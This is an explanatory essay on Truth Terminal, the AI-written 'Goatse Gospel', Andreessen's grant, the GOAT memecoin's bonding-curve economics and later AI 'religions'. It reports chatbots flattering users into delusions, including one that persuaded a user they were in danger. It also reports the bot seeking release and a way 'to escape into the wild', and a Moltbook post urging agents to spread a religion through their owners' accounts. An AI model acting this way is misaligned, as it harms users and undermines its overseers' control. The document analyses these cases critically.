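The Goatse Gospel takes its name from goatse, a 1990s shock photograph of a naked man stretching his anus open with both hands. Two instances of Claude wrote the first version in the Infinite Backrooms in spring 2024. By October, a token named after the joke had a market capitalisation of hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of the people who passed the gospel on believed that AI systems had founded a religion on their own, though few seem to have believed the gospel itself.

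### What the gospel teaches

The gospel's main claim is that seeing and understanding the picture gives a person deep insight into existence. This resembles Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that promised salvation through secret knowledge, or gnosis. One Backrooms passage contains the phrase "the Great Goatse of Gnosis". In another, which Pirate Wires reproduces, looking into goatse means looking into both God's anus and one's own, so the believer and God are the same. The verse calls suffering part of a "playful dance of Totality", an idea close to Hindu accounts of creation as divine play. It also borrows "I Am That I Am" and "the Alpha and the Omega" from the Bible.

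The Buddhist motifs centre on emptiness. The opening in the picture becomes a void that gives birth to everything and swallows it again. Ayrey called the picture a mandala, a diagram that Buddhists and Hindus use as a focus for meditation.

Pranksters used to send people a disguised link to the photograph. Victims saw something unforgettable and often wanted to trick someone else into seeing it. A religious convert also has a sudden vision and wants to share it, so the gospel could present the prank as a conversion with very few changes.

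The "Singularity" in "Goatse Singularity" is a joke about AI, referring to a hypothetical future point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding. Truth Terminal's posts used the phrase loosely, for something to think about, the subject of a film it wanted to make and the event it existed to promote. The singularity looks more like a running joke than a fixed goal, although the LessWrong reconstruction describes it as a consistent mission. In a Backrooms conversation that Ettinger quotes, the model didn't include it when listing its goals, which were self-improvement, more computing power, a token launch, films, a research lab, fart jokes and forests.

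### Where the religious language came from

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, and Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion, studied very similar text in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024). The paper analyses two conversations that Shanahan had with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, the month the Backrooms opened. In the first, which ran to 43,000 words, Shanahan began by "whispering" to Claude that no one would see its answer, then asked for a story about its situation. The second ran to 14,000 words and used a variation on the Backrooms prompt, so that Claude played the command line of an all-powerful computer.

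The paper traces the sources of Claude's ideas without addressing whether Claude meant anything it wrote. It identifies material from Judaism, Christianity, Hinduism, Buddhism, Taoism, Gnosticism, paganism and the New Age movement, but no specifically Islamic terms. Claude also used the vocabulary of technological prophecy and lines from *The Matrix*. It misquoted a Buddhist mantra and a ritual text by the occultist Aleister Crowley, which suggests it was recombining patterns rather than reciting scripture.

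Shanahan's prompts strongly influenced the result. Claude took on the identity of Maitreya, the Buddha of a future age, after he asked it to. It whispered when he whispered and sipped tea because he had offered some. When it refused to describe its own annihilation, he argued that this instance would cease to exist after the conversation anyway, and it eventually continued.

The study makes the gospel less mysterious, since almost all of its religious elements were already common in the kind of text that language models learn from. But it is a close reading of only two conversations with one person. According to the study, systematic research would be needed to show how each prompt shaped the text. The study also can't explain why goatse came up in the Backrooms.

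The same influences may explain why readers found such writing meaningful. In the Church Times column *AIs awaken 'demigods' (or so they say . . .)*, Brown (2025) points out that the models learned from science fiction and Californian Buddhism, which had also shaped their users' imaginations. For example, a reader who has seen *The Matrix* and read a little about Zen already knows how to respond to a machine that claims to be waking up.

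### From a transcript to a token

Ayrey selected the goatse conversation from the Backrooms and based a mock academic paper on it. The paper came from the "Department of Divine Shitposting" at the "University of Unbridled Speculation", according to Blockworks. It also argued, apparently seriously, that religious ideas from language models might "break human cognitive and cultural constraints". After the paper, people could cite the gospel as an example of a broader phenomenon.

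Truth Terminal then promoted the gospel on X. Unlike a paper, the bot could reach people who weren't looking for the idea by bringing up goatse in reply to anyone, at any hour. On 10 October 2024 it also introduced a new character, Goatseus Maximus, and promised to keep writing about it "until I manifest it into existence".

X users turned these events into a story that was easy to repeat. In a widely read post that October, the account AISafetyMemes wrote that two AIs had created a meme and that another AI had discovered it, become obsessed with it and spread it. This version made the story more appealing by leaving out Ayrey, who was involved in each of these steps.

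A crypto token gave people a financial reason to spread the parody religion. About an hour after the bot posted about Goatseus Maximus, an X user showed it a new token of that name. Anyone who held the token would profit if strangers found the religion fascinating. *I have galloped into the infinite abyss upon a $GOAT*, a post by the crypto research firm Delphi Digital, imitates the bot's prophetic style and calls the coin "a creation from the far side of the singularity". It then gives newcomers a history of the Backrooms, with dates. The post may be a sincere endorsement of the coin written in a joking style.

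The account gained much of its following after the GOAT token launched. It had about 8,000 followers after its first week in the public eye in July, 63,400 in mid-October, when GOAT was about a week old, and 113,000 later that month. It gained about 50,000 of these in roughly a week of news about the coin, almost as many as in the three months before, and some of the earlier growth probably also came after the launch. People who followed the account did not necessarily believe in its religion.

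### Do memetics and hyperstition explain it?

Memetics is the theory that ideas, or memes, evolve roughly as genes do. People copy them, the copies vary, and the versions they copy most readily become common. Ayrey explains the gospel this way, and said he recognised it as "quite a sticky meme" as soon as he saw it.

A small change in people's willingness to repeat a joke can decide whether it spreads. As an invented example, suppose each person who repeats a joke reaches 50 new readers, and 1 per cent of them repeat it in turn. Each round is then half the size of the last, and after ten rounds almost nothing remains. If 3 per cent repeat it instead, each round is one and a half times the size of the last, and the tenth is about 58 times the starting size.

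Memetics attributes that willingness to the content of the idea. The gospel was shocking and easy to vary, and it shrank from a long transcript to a paper, then to a two-word slogan and finally to the four-letter symbol GOAT. But people shorten most things they repeat often. Calling a meme sticky because it spread explains nothing unless someone measured its stickiness beforehand. Ayrey says he noticed the stickiness early, but he then trained a model that repeated the meme for months, so its later success isn't a fair test of his judgement.

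Other coins suggest that the doctrine mattered less than the AI connection and the chance of profit. The memecoin Turbo, which a digital artist made mostly with GPT-4, had no AI-written gospel but reached a market capitalisation of $77 million in May 2023 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023, *This artist just made a memecoin that skyrocketed*). Fartcoin, which also came from Truth Terminal's posts, was based on a fart joke rather than a theology, yet its peak was nearly twice as high as GOAT's. The comparison is rough because market conditions differed each time, but Fartcoin's higher peak suggests that traders didn't need the gospel.

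Hyperstition is a fiction that helps to make itself true. The idea comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group active at Warwick University from about 1993 to 2003. People usually explain the word as a blend of "hype" and "superstition", though Martel notes in a dissertation that its origin is disputed. Nick Land, one of the group's founders, defined hyperstition in 2015 as the experimental science of self-fulfilling prophecies. He said that a hyperstition, unlike a superstition, which is merely false, causes its own reality by existing as an idea. He thought capitalist economies were especially prone to hyperstition because confidence affects what happens in them.

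Shanahan and Singler call the GOAT case "a vivid illustration of the power of hyperstition", and the order of events supports them. The bot wrote that it would bring Goatseus Maximus into existence, and a token with that name soon followed. But Truth Terminal also planned films, forests and a data centre. The token was the only item that a stranger could make within minutes, at almost no cost and with a chance of profit. The prophecy gave the token its name, and the launchpad and the hope of profit explain why someone created it so quickly. The rise in price was also self-fulfilling, as it is for any memecoin that people buy because they expect others to buy.

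The idea of hyperstition helps more to explain an earlier stage, when Ayrey trained the model. His paper described a religion made by AI, and after he put it into the training data, a model began preaching that religion. A fiction about AI changed how an AI behaved through training, not through novelty or money. Shanahan and Singler discuss a hopeful version of this, in which people publish stories about benevolent AI so that future models learn to play benevolent characters. The basic mechanism is real, since fine-tuning relies on it. But Ayrey's paper was prominent in a small training set, while a story posted online would be a tiny part of a very large one.

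### Crustafarianism

A second parody religion, Crustafarianism, appeared in January 2026 on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and people mostly watch. It is about lobsters, which moult their shells to grow. Its five tenets turn the limitations of AI agents into doctrine. They include "memory is sacred", meaning that an agent should record everything, and "the shell is mutable", meaning that change is good, according to RealClearReligion's *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion, Crustafarianism* (2026). Recording everything is useful to an agent that loses its working memory between sessions.

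The religion's origin story resembles Truth Terminal's. On 30 January an X user called rk wrote that their agent had designed the religion, built its website and written its theology overnight, and that they "woke up to 43 prophets". The crypto news site ForkLog reproduced the post and told readers that agents on Moltbook act autonomously.

Researchers disagree about how much of this the agents did themselves. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that religion "emerges organically" on Moltbook, though it leaves open whether the agents were only reproducing patterns from their training data. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traces Crustafarianism to agents that posted at irregular times, which it treats as a sign of human involvement because agents left to themselves post on a schedule. It also uses an interruption as a natural experiment. When owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, topics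 that people had seeded became 2.5 to 7 times less common, while other content persisted.

The timing evidence favours human involvement but doesn't show what the people did, and a fad can fade without anyone withdrawing support. Interviews in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) suggest that Moltbook users mostly influenced their agents by giving them source material, direction and limits, rather than by controlling individual posts. One user's agent described the arrangement as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". So rk's agent probably did write the theology overnight, but within a set-up that rk had chosen.

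One post also asked agents to spread Crustafarianism by carrying the "Clawspel" to Discord, Slack and their owners' social media accounts, and included a command for installing the church's files. *Mind Viruses* (2026) counted fewer than ten posts by other agents that passed on the command, and concluded that probably no self-spreading idea had succeeded on Moltbook. The paper notes that people who found the website interesting may have done some of the spreading.

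Crustafarianism was tiny on the forum itself. *Agents in the Wild* counted 153 posts and 51 subscribers in its group. The study's other figures imply about 137,500 posts in total, so the religion accounted for roughly one post in 900. Subscribing takes an agent no effort and isn't evidence of belief. The human participants were mostly enjoying the puns, but one Christian newsletter, *AI "religion" mocks the Christian faith, Pope Leo urges no AI-generated homilies*, took the parody seriously enough to treat a bot called "Jesus Crust" as a heretic.

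### The "spiral" beliefs of 2025

In 2025 some chatbot users came to sincerely hold religious beliefs about AI. Reports about them use the word "spiral" in two ways. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes online "spiral" or "spiralism" communities that share a belief in a digital awakening. In a "delusional spiral", a long conversation with a chatbot gradually strengthens a false belief, which may have nothing to do with spirals or religion.

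Each user developed a version of these beliefs in private with a chatbot, and no one wrote a central scripture. The versions probably resemble one another because the models do. Chatbots can also supply the symbol. In *The Automatic Faith Project* (2025), an experiment by the university news site Bulldog News, several chatbots made up religions on request, and the Chinese model DeepSeek gave its religion a "Luminous Spiral" as an emblem. This is a single example, and spirals are an old religious symbol.

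Chatbots strengthen such beliefs partly through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that this can mislead even a perfectly rational reasoner. In a simpler example, a user gives a 1 per cent chance to the idea that the chatbot is a god, and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the idea is true. Ten agreements multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, from 99 to 1 against to about 10 to 1 in favour, a probability of 91 per cent. The user's arithmetic is correct, but if the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement is not evidence, because it would have agreed even if the idea were false.

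Some chatbots did more than agree with users. In one case in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a user discussing AI sentience with a chatbot brought up articles and friends' objections. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that discovering a suppressed truth had put the user in danger. Research assistants who graded conversations for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and encouraged delusions, while GPT-5 more often calmed the user down.

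No one knows how many people hold these beliefs. A moderator of a Reddit forum for AI enthusiasts said he had banned more than 100 people whose chatbots had convinced them that they had created or become a god, and he guessed that tens of thousands were affected. The Human Line Project, which collects cases of chatbot-related delusion, has documented almost 300, including some that aren't religious. Neither the moderator nor the project used a representative sample.

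In the worst cases, the consequences include psychiatric hospital stays, suicide and homicide. But *From chatbots to astral intelligences* (Treasure, 2025) describes people with AI-related spiritual beliefs who show no signs of paranoia or delusion. In a later essay, Singler compares the effect to reading horoscopes, where people take general statements as personal, and notes that Spiritualism developed alongside the telegraph. She also wonders whether the press would have worried as much if the beliefs had not been religious.

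### GPTheology

Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) tried to survey religious talk about AI more broadly in *Prompts and Prayers*, which uses the word "GPTheology" for the treatment of ChatGPT and similar models as semi-divine oracles. They searched six Reddit forums, five on technology or philosophy and one on Christianity, for phrases such as "AI god", "worship AI" and "pray to AI". For each theme, they took the 30 top-ranked posts and up to ten comments on each, collecting 2,051 texts in total.

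A small language model, Llama 3 8B, then extracted 7,857 short religious or spiritual statements from these texts. A program repeatedly replaced the two most similar statements with a summary written by the model, until it had 29 trees of related ideas. The paper identifies four main themes in the results: AI as apocalypse, AI as saviour, everyday use of chatbots as ritual, and conflict with established religions.

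The paper concludes that new belief systems are developing around AI, but its method can't show how common such beliefs are. A search for "worship AI" will find people discussing the worship of AI, including Christians who condemn it. The paper also draws its own parallels, such as between prompts and prayer, but few users may think of a prompt that way.

The study also has trouble telling believers from people who are joking. It quotes one user who is polite to chatbots so that they will spare him "when the AI revolution comes", and another who is ready to die for the "AI Goddess". The study acknowledges that the first was joking and the second may have been. But the language model reduced each post to short statements before the program grouped them, and without the surrounding conversation, a joke about serving a goddess can look exactly like a sincere vow.

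## Why did Marc Andreessen give the account $50,000?

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and later a16z, has said that he found Truth Terminal funny and wanted to fund its experiments. He offered it $50,000 in bitcoin after a public exchange of less than two days, and the money went to a wallet that Ayrey controlled.

### The exchange on X

The number X assigns to each post encodes when it was published, so the post numbers listed in *Truth Terminal a reconstruction of events*, the LessWrong post mentioned earlier, give a more exact timeline than people's memories. Ayrey raised the subject of money first. At 06:19 UTC on 8 July he posted a screenshot of what the bot had told him it would do with $5 million. At 07:31 Andreessen posted "FREE Truth Terminal". At 10:34 the next day the bot listed its plans, which included a film about the Goatse Singularity and a cryptocurrency. Andreessen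 offered the $50,000 at 00:57 on 10 July.

It was then about six in the evening on 9 July in California, which is why Protos dates the gift to that day, while International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* puts the conversation on Wednesday, 10 July.

According to International Business Times, the negotiation began with who would buy whom. The bot wrote that it and Andreessen were discussing "buying me and releasing me". It refused to be bought and asked for a "mandate" that people respect its intentions. Andreessen replied, "I thought you wanted to buy me." The bot answered that this had been its first idea, but it now preferred to oblige him to release it, or an equally good model, as open source for anyone to download. Andreessen then suggested a grant instead of an investment and asked what the bot needed.

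The bot asked for "a CPU to call my own", $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" in case it could no longer earn money. A grant of $50,000 left $5,000 to $20,000 for the computer after the other two items. The bot also described a token that only people who had interacted with it enough could buy, so that only people with a genuine interest in the bot could sabotage it. Andreessen called the terms "acceptable", asked for a bitcoin address and sent the money.

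Other reports describe the requests differently. Walker (2024), in *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*, wrote on 10 July that the bot planned to pay for computing, set up a Discord server and hire some humans. Walker's later BBC article, *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person* (2025), adds that the bot wanted a "stipend" for Ayrey and "a chance to escape into the wild". The bot may well have posted all of these requests over the two days.

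The stipend raises a conflict of interest because Ayrey filtered the bot's posts before they went out, so he may have approved a request for his own pay. He said that week that he was checking the posts for "isms and infohazards", meaning prejudice and harmful information.

Sources also disagree about whose wallet received the bitcoin. International Business Times calls it the bot's, and the LessWrong post calls it Ayrey's. Both descriptions fit, because the bot's account published the address and Ayrey held its private key. Andreessen later said that the bot had written as if it owned a bitcoin wallet before it had one, and that Ayrey then set one up. Andreessen could appear to pay a fictional character because a bitcoin transfer needs only an address, whereas a bank transfer would have required an account in the name of a person or company. After the gift, Conor Grogan, a director at Coinbase,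 offered to help the bot generate a secure wallet.

### Andreessen's reasons

Andreessen explained the gift in a16z's podcast episode *How An AI Bot Became a Crypto Millionaire* (22 October 2024). ChainCatcher's retranslated transcript gives his reasons, though not his exact words. The BBC article quotes one phrase of his, "no-strings attached grant".

Andreessen gave the money mainly because the bot made him laugh. He complained that the big companies' chatbots sound like scolding schoolteachers and personnel managers, and he admired the hobbyists who were trying to make language models funnier, who reminded him of the hackers of the early internet. He said that a16z already gave small research grants to such hobbyists to let them follow their ideas and see what came of it. It isn't clear whether this money came from that programme or from his own pocket, though a16z's episode page describes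 the grant as his decision.

Andreessen first thought of sending the bot a term sheet, the document in which an investor proposes a price and conditions. By his own account, he dropped the idea because the bot had no coherent business plan, although it had plenty of ideas, such as buying its own servers and living beside a stream in a forest. This may explain why he gave a grant instead of investing. He may also have been responding to the bot, which had refused to be bought in the public thread before he proposed the grant. The refusal would have made no difference, however, if he had already decided not to invest.

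Andreessen also had related business interests. He sat on the board of Meta, which made the underlying model, and his firm invests in crypto. On the podcast, he and his co-host Ben Horowitz moved quickly from discussing the bot to arguing that machines should pay one another in cryptocurrency and that American regulators were standing in the way. But they made this argument three months after the gift, when they could already cite GOAT as a spectacular example, so it is weak evidence of what he wanted in July. Amusement and a habit of making small grants are enough to explain the gift, which was a minor sum for a billionaire.

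The LessWrong post says Andreessen gave the money so that the bot could promote its religion. Neither the exchange nor the podcast supports this. The religion came up in the bot's plans for a film, but the needs he accepted were computing, tuning and a financial reserve.

### How he checked that the bot was real

Andreessen at first suspected that Ayrey was a comic genius writing the posts himself. He messaged Ayrey privately, and Ayrey sent back a large collection of chat logs. Andreessen concluded that a model had produced the text, because Ayrey could have written it himself only if he were one of the funniest people alive and had a great deal of free time.

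The amount of text in the logs is reasonable evidence that no person typed it all. But the logs came from Ayrey, whose honesty was in question, and they couldn't show how he chose which posts to publish. Ayrey told the BBC that Andreessen wanted to know whether the bot was truly autonomous and sent the money once he was satisfied. Logs can't establish that, and Ayrey was openly filtering the posts at the time. Andreessen could have learned more by sending the model his own questions and reading every draft, or by running a copy himself, but he didn't describe doing either on the podcast.

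It is also unclear how long he spent checking. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that he and Ayrey had been in direct contact before the transfer, which matches what Ayrey told the BBC. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin* says that months of private messages came first. This is impossible if the checking began after the bot appeared on X, because its first post came only 22 days before the offer. The claim probably comes from the podcast, which mentions a few months of messages. ChainCatcher's transcript attributes this line to Horowitz, but it is Andreessen who then describes receiving Ayrey's logs. Most of those messages must have followed the gift. Andreessen's memory for dates was unreliable in any case, since he also said the account had been on X for eight or nine months when it had been there for four.

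### What a grant without conditions gave him

With a grant, Andreessen could keep up the joke of dealing with the bot directly. An investor normally receives shares or some other claim on future profits, and often a say in how the business is run. A language model can't issue shares or sign a contract, so an investment would have required an agreement with Ayrey or a company of his, which would have made it obvious that a person was on the other side of the deal.

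The grant gave Andreessen no share in the project, no right to repayment and no control over spending. He wrote that he looked forward to updates, but nobody had to send him any. Whatever he meant by "acceptable", he also could not fulfil the bot's wish to be released as open source, because Ayrey had the model's weights.

In return, Andreessen got a public experiment to watch and a good story for his podcast. Having no stake also helped him later, when he wanted to distance himself from the GOAT coin. Index.vn quotes him denying any role or financial interest in it.

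### Where the money went

The only reported expense is the $1,000 for the image generator. Andreessen said in October 2024 that $49,000 remained. Neither he nor Ayrey appears to have published a record of how the grant was spent, and there is no report that anyone bought the bot its own computer.

One possible use of the grant was the token the bot had described to Andreessen. In early August, the bot posted about launching one called $TRUTH. Tech Policy Press' *The Rise and Fall and Rise Again* notes that Ayrey also signalled interest in a token that month. But there is no evidence that any of the grant went to either plan.

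By December 2024, spending required approval from both Ayrey and a group called the Truth Terminal council, according to TechCrunch. In October, Ayrey had said that he managed the wallet. By December, the holdings had reached about $37.5 million on paper, largely because people kept sending the bot tokens. The original $50,000 was about 0.13 per cent of this, so few people had much reason to ask what had happened to it.

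### Did the bot talk him into it?

Ayrey told the BBC that the bot "seduced" the money out of Andreessen. The model's text did help secure the money. Andreessen noticed the account because its posts amused him, asked it what it needed, and paid roughly what it requested. If Ayrey had submitted a sober grant proposal for language model research under his own name, Andreessen might never have read it.

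Andreessen needed little persuading. He was calling for the bot's freedom more than a day before he offered any money, he proposed the grant himself, and he didn't try to negotiate a smaller sum. Many accounts on X ask rich people for money and get nothing, and nobody writes about them. One success with an unusually willing donor is weak evidence of how persuasive such a bot would be with anyone else.

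The bot's plans for the money also depended on who was asking. It gave Andreessen a rough budget. When Know Your Meme asked the same week, it said it would make Ayrey sing silly songs about goatse and then campaign to make him prime minister of New Zealand. Index.vn reports that the bot's first question after the grant was about buying a yacht, and that when Ayrey said the money wouldn't stretch to one, it asked about cheaper yachts. Index.vn gets several dates wrong, so the yacht story may be unreliable. The bot also demanded protection from "tokenisation" while planning a token. A language model that continues whatever conversation it is in would produce varied answers like these, and the variation makes the budget poor evidence of a settled plan.

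Ayrey did everything that the bot couldn't do by producing text. He posted the screenshot, approved the bot's replies, provided the wallet and received the bitcoin. Tech Policy Press calls him "the agent's agent", since he acted for the bot after consulting it. Kevin Munger, a political scientist quoted by the BBC, expects people to use such tools "to convince people to send their owners money", though he does not suggest that Ayrey did anything illegal. Munger's description fits the July transfer well without assuming that the model has desires.

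### The audience it brought

Andreessen's attention probably helped the account more than his money did. Helm writes in The Information that the bot had a few dozen followers before Andreessen followed it and began to chat with it. Walker's 2024 report describes a following that had grown steadily among AI enthusiasts and "effective accelerationists", who want technology to advance as fast as possible. Both descriptions can be true if the steady growth started from almost nothing. About a week after Andreessen followed the account and began chatting with it, it had roughly 8,000 followers.

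The bot also took up goatse and became much cruder in the same few days, which may explain some of this growth. But Andreessen supplied the readers that the new jokes needed in order to spread.

Andreessen's $50,000 in bitcoin gave the account both funding and publicity. If he had sent it privately, the project would have gained very little new audience. His followers would have seen him joke with the bot even without the gift, but Know Your Meme and International Business Times would not have had their headlines about a billionaire paying an AI. Supposedly human accounts soon began asking the bot for work in its replies.

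Protos writes that for three months after the news, many people followed the bot and its bitcoin wallet, wondering whether it would find a way to make more money. a16z's episode page credits the grant with prompting the bot's ambition to launch a token, but the bot had already listed a cryptocurrency among its plans more than 14 hours before Andreessen made his offer. Pirate Wires more cautiously says that the grant and the goatse fixation together indirectly set off the memecoin frenzy.

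The account had nearly 250,000 followers by October 2025, so the 8,000 followers it had in July 2024 would make up only about 3 per cent of that audience. But they followed the account before GOAT existed and already knew the bot as an AI with its own money.

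## How did GOAT reach a billion-dollar valuation?

GOAT's market capitalisation rose from about $4,000 at its launch on 10 October 2024 to about $1.36 billion on 17 November. Truth Terminal gave the token its name and its first audience, and its endorsement probably brought in many more buyers. But the price had already risen several hundredfold before the endorsement, and the market capitalisation didn't pass $1 billion until five weeks after it, during a general crypto rally. A billion-dollar market capitalisation also doesn't mean that buyers had put a billion dollars into the token.

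### The evening of 10 October 2024

The numbers X assigned to the posts date the launch to the minute. All times are UTC.

- 20:11: Truth Terminal, writing about an imaginary species, posted "I think I'm going to call them Goatseus Maximus".
- 21:17: An X user called chev showed the bot a new token of that name.
- 23:16: Ayrey publicly asked the bot whether it endorsed the token and whether it would buy any.
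- 23:28: The bot posted "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana" and called it a funny meme.

By then it was past noon on 11 October in New Zealand, and some reports date the endorsement to that day. The token's creator was a pump.fun user known only as @EZX7c1, according to Know Your Meme's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)*. This person had made the token for less than $2, within 66 minutes of the bot's first post about the name, as reported in CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024). Several users then sent the bot the token's address with the words "Manifestation complete".

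Ayrey said he had no part in creating GOAT, and no evidence contradicts him. But he influenced the endorsement, because he asked the bot whether it endorsed the token and could have held back its answer. A language model is much more likely to endorse a token when asked than in an unprompted post. Ayrey didn't introduce the bot to the subject, though. CoinDesk dates a post calling Goatseus Maximus "a great meme" to 10 October and the endorsement to 11 October, so the bot was probably praising the meme before he asked.

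Token holders also kept tagging the bot. CoinDesk writes that the bot absorbed these messages into its training data, but there is no sign that Ayrey retrained the model that evening. More likely, the messages were added to the text the model was continuing, as other replies on X were.

### How pump.fun set the first price

*Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) describes the formula that pump.fun used to price new tokens in September 2025. The site issued 1 billion units of each token, offered 793.1 million for sale and kept 206.9 million in reserve. The formula priced the token as if it were trading in a pool of 30 SOL, Solana's own currency, and 1.073 billion tokens. The 30 SOL and 279.9 million of those tokens were imaginary and served only to set the starting price.

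As in other memecoin pools, the amount of SOL, x, times the number of tokens, y, stays constant:

x · y = k

In a constant-product pool, the amount of SOL (x) times the number of tokens (y) equals a constant k, which here is 30 × 1.073 billion. The price of one token is x / y. A buyer adds SOL and removes tokens, which raises the price. Since y = k / x, the price also equals x² / k, so it grows with the square of the SOL in the pool.

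Ignoring fees, the first person to spend 1 SOL receives 34.6 million tokens, or 3.5 per cent of the supply. Once buyers have spent 84 SOL, the next 1 SOL buys 2.5 million. At 85 SOL, the price is about 14.7 times the starting price, or (115 / 30)² times. The token then "graduates", which means Pump.fun puts the 85 SOL and the reserved tokens into an ordinary pool on an exchange. Trading continues there under the same rule, but without the imaginary money.

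Few tokens graduate. Marino and colleagues counted 4,338 that did among 655,770, or about one in 150. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025), which covers the period when graduates moved to the Raydium exchange, found that the daily graduation rate never reached 2 per cent.

If the formula had the same settings in October 2024, GOAT started with a market capitalisation of about 28 SOL and graduated at about 411 SOL, or roughly $3,900 and $57,000 at the time, when one SOL was worth about $138. CoinDesk puts the market capitalisation at just over $1.8 million before the bot began posting about the token. GOAT had therefore graduated and risen another thirtyfold within about three and a quarter hours of the post that gave it its name.

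The money for this growth came from buyers. Sellers on pump.fun can take out only the real SOL that buyers have put in, so an early buyer's profit is a transfer from later buyers (Gafarov, 2026, *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*).

### The peak and the long fall

By 16 October, GOAT's market capitalisation was about $300 million. A trader had turned 5 SOL, worth $692, into $2.44 million in five days (SolanaFloor, 2024). A typo then made people doubt the bot, and the price fell from $0.40 to $0.20 before recovering to $0.38 (Coinspeaker, *GOAT Meme Coin Rebounds after 50% Drop in One Day*).

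GOAT's market value reached $920 million on 24 October, the highest of any pump.fun token up to then (The Block, *Pump.fun hits record revenue amid AI and memecoin frenzy*). By the next day the token had lost nearly 17 per cent, and other tokens endorsed by Truth Terminal had also fallen (The Block, *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop*, 2024). On 12 November GOAT's market value reached $991 million (Gitonga, *Goatseus Maximus market cap nears $1B amid social hype*, 2024).

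GOAT peaked on 17 November at $1.36 per token, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*. Almost exactly a billion tokens were in circulation, so the market capitalisation was about $1.36 billion. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* gives a high of $1.35. Such small differences are normal because the trackers combine prices from different exchanges.

By 19 December, GOAT's market capitalisation had fallen to $510 million, according to Fortune (2024). MarketBeat's *Goatseus Maximus Crypto Price Prediction, Value and Chart (GOAT)* lists it at $78.8 million on 4 September 2025. The fall slowed in 2026. Delta's *Goatseus Maximus* shows $13.8 million on 12 August, slightly more than in June.

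On 24 November 2026 one GOAT cost $0.0102, more than 99 per cent below its peak, and the market capitalisation was $10.15 million, according to Solana Compass' *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Coin Price*. Four days earlier the price briefly fell to $0.0080, below the record low of $0.01162 that CoinGecko had previously listed but still far above the price in the first hours after launch.

### How little money a large valuation needs

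Suppose a pool holds $1 million and 10 million tokens, and the token's total supply is 1 billion. The price is $0.10, so the market capitalisation is $100 million. The constant k is 1 million × 10 million, or 10 trillion.

To double the price, buyers must multiply the dollars in the pool by the square root of 2, because the price grows with the square of that amount. They add about $414,000, which brings the pool to about $1,414,000, and receive 2.93 million tokens in return. The market capitalisation has doubled to $200 million, so each dollar they spent added about $241 to it.

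Selling has the opposite effect. Suppose that a holder instead sells 10 million tokens into the original pool. They are worth $1 million at the latest price. The pool's tokens double to 20 million, so its dollars must halve. The holder receives $500,000, the price falls to $0.025 and the market capitalisation drops to $25 million. In general, selling n tokens yields

x · n / (y + n)

The amount sellers receive is always less than x, no matter how many tokens they sell. The 990 million tokens outside the pool are worth $99 million on paper. If all their owners sold and nobody bought, they would receive $990,000 in total.

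The example exaggerates how quickly the value would disappear, because a popular token usually trades in several pools and on ordinary exchanges, and new buyers may arrive while others are selling. But GOAT had a similar gap between its market capitalisation and the money in its largest pool in November 2026. Solana Compass lists about $1.02 million in that pool, apparently counting both sides. The two sides of a constant-product pool are always equal in value, so the pool held about $510,000 in dollars and 50 million GOAT. If every holder had tried to sell there, they could have withdrawn at most 5 per cent of the $10.15 million market capitalisation.

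The bot's own holding was small enough for its paper value to be a better guide to what it could sell for. On 15 October 2024 its wallet held 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024). In the example pool, that many tokens would be worth $193,000 on paper but sell for about $162,000, pushing the price down by 30 per cent. The real market was much larger. SolanaFloor reported $119 million of trading on Solana in 24 hours, nearly 190 times the value of the bot's GOAT. Selling in small amounts over several days might have raised close to the paper value, provided nobody noticed.

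But the wallet was public, and thousands of people were watching it. If one misspelled word could halve the price, a sale by the bot that had endorsed the token might have lowered it at least as much. At half the price, the holding would have sold for about $317,000. The amount it could raise therefore depended more on how traders would interpret a sale than on the size of any liquidity pool.

The holding reached $1 million when GOAT passed about $0.52, and it peaked at $2.6 million. On 24 November 2026, the same tokens were worth about $19,700, and selling them in the largest pool would have brought in about $19,000.

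### Did the endorsement cause the rise?

Many explanations of GOAT's rise credit Truth Terminal. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) says that the bot received a wallet containing GOAT and raised the wallet's value to over $1 million by promoting the token. Arkham goes further and treats the case as proof that an AI could orchestrate a narrative that sustains a market worth millions.

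The timing supports this only partly. GOAT's market capitalisation rose about 465-fold (nearly nine doublings) between launch and the endorsement, and about 755-fold (nine and a half doublings) from there to the peak. The early doublings took little money, because 85 SOL, then about $11,800, was enough to take a token through the pump.fun stage. The later ones took far more and account for nearly all of the gain in dollars.

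The bot could still have caused much of the early rise. It had coined the name that evening and said it would keep writing about Goatseus Maximus, so the first buyers may well have been betting that it would endorse the token. If so, part of the endorsement's effect was already in the price when it came.

On 21 October 2024 the bot briefly endorsed another coin, RUSSELL, whose price reportedly rose by 30 per cent within hours. This is better evidence that the bot's endorsements moved prices than GOAT alone, because the bot had not inspired RUSSELL's name or spent months building a story around it. But memecoins often move this much without an endorsement, and the rise may have needed very little money. In a constant-product pool, a 30 per cent rise requires buyers to increase the pool's dollar holdings by 14 per cent. If those holdings were $50,000, one person could have caused the rise with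 $7,000.

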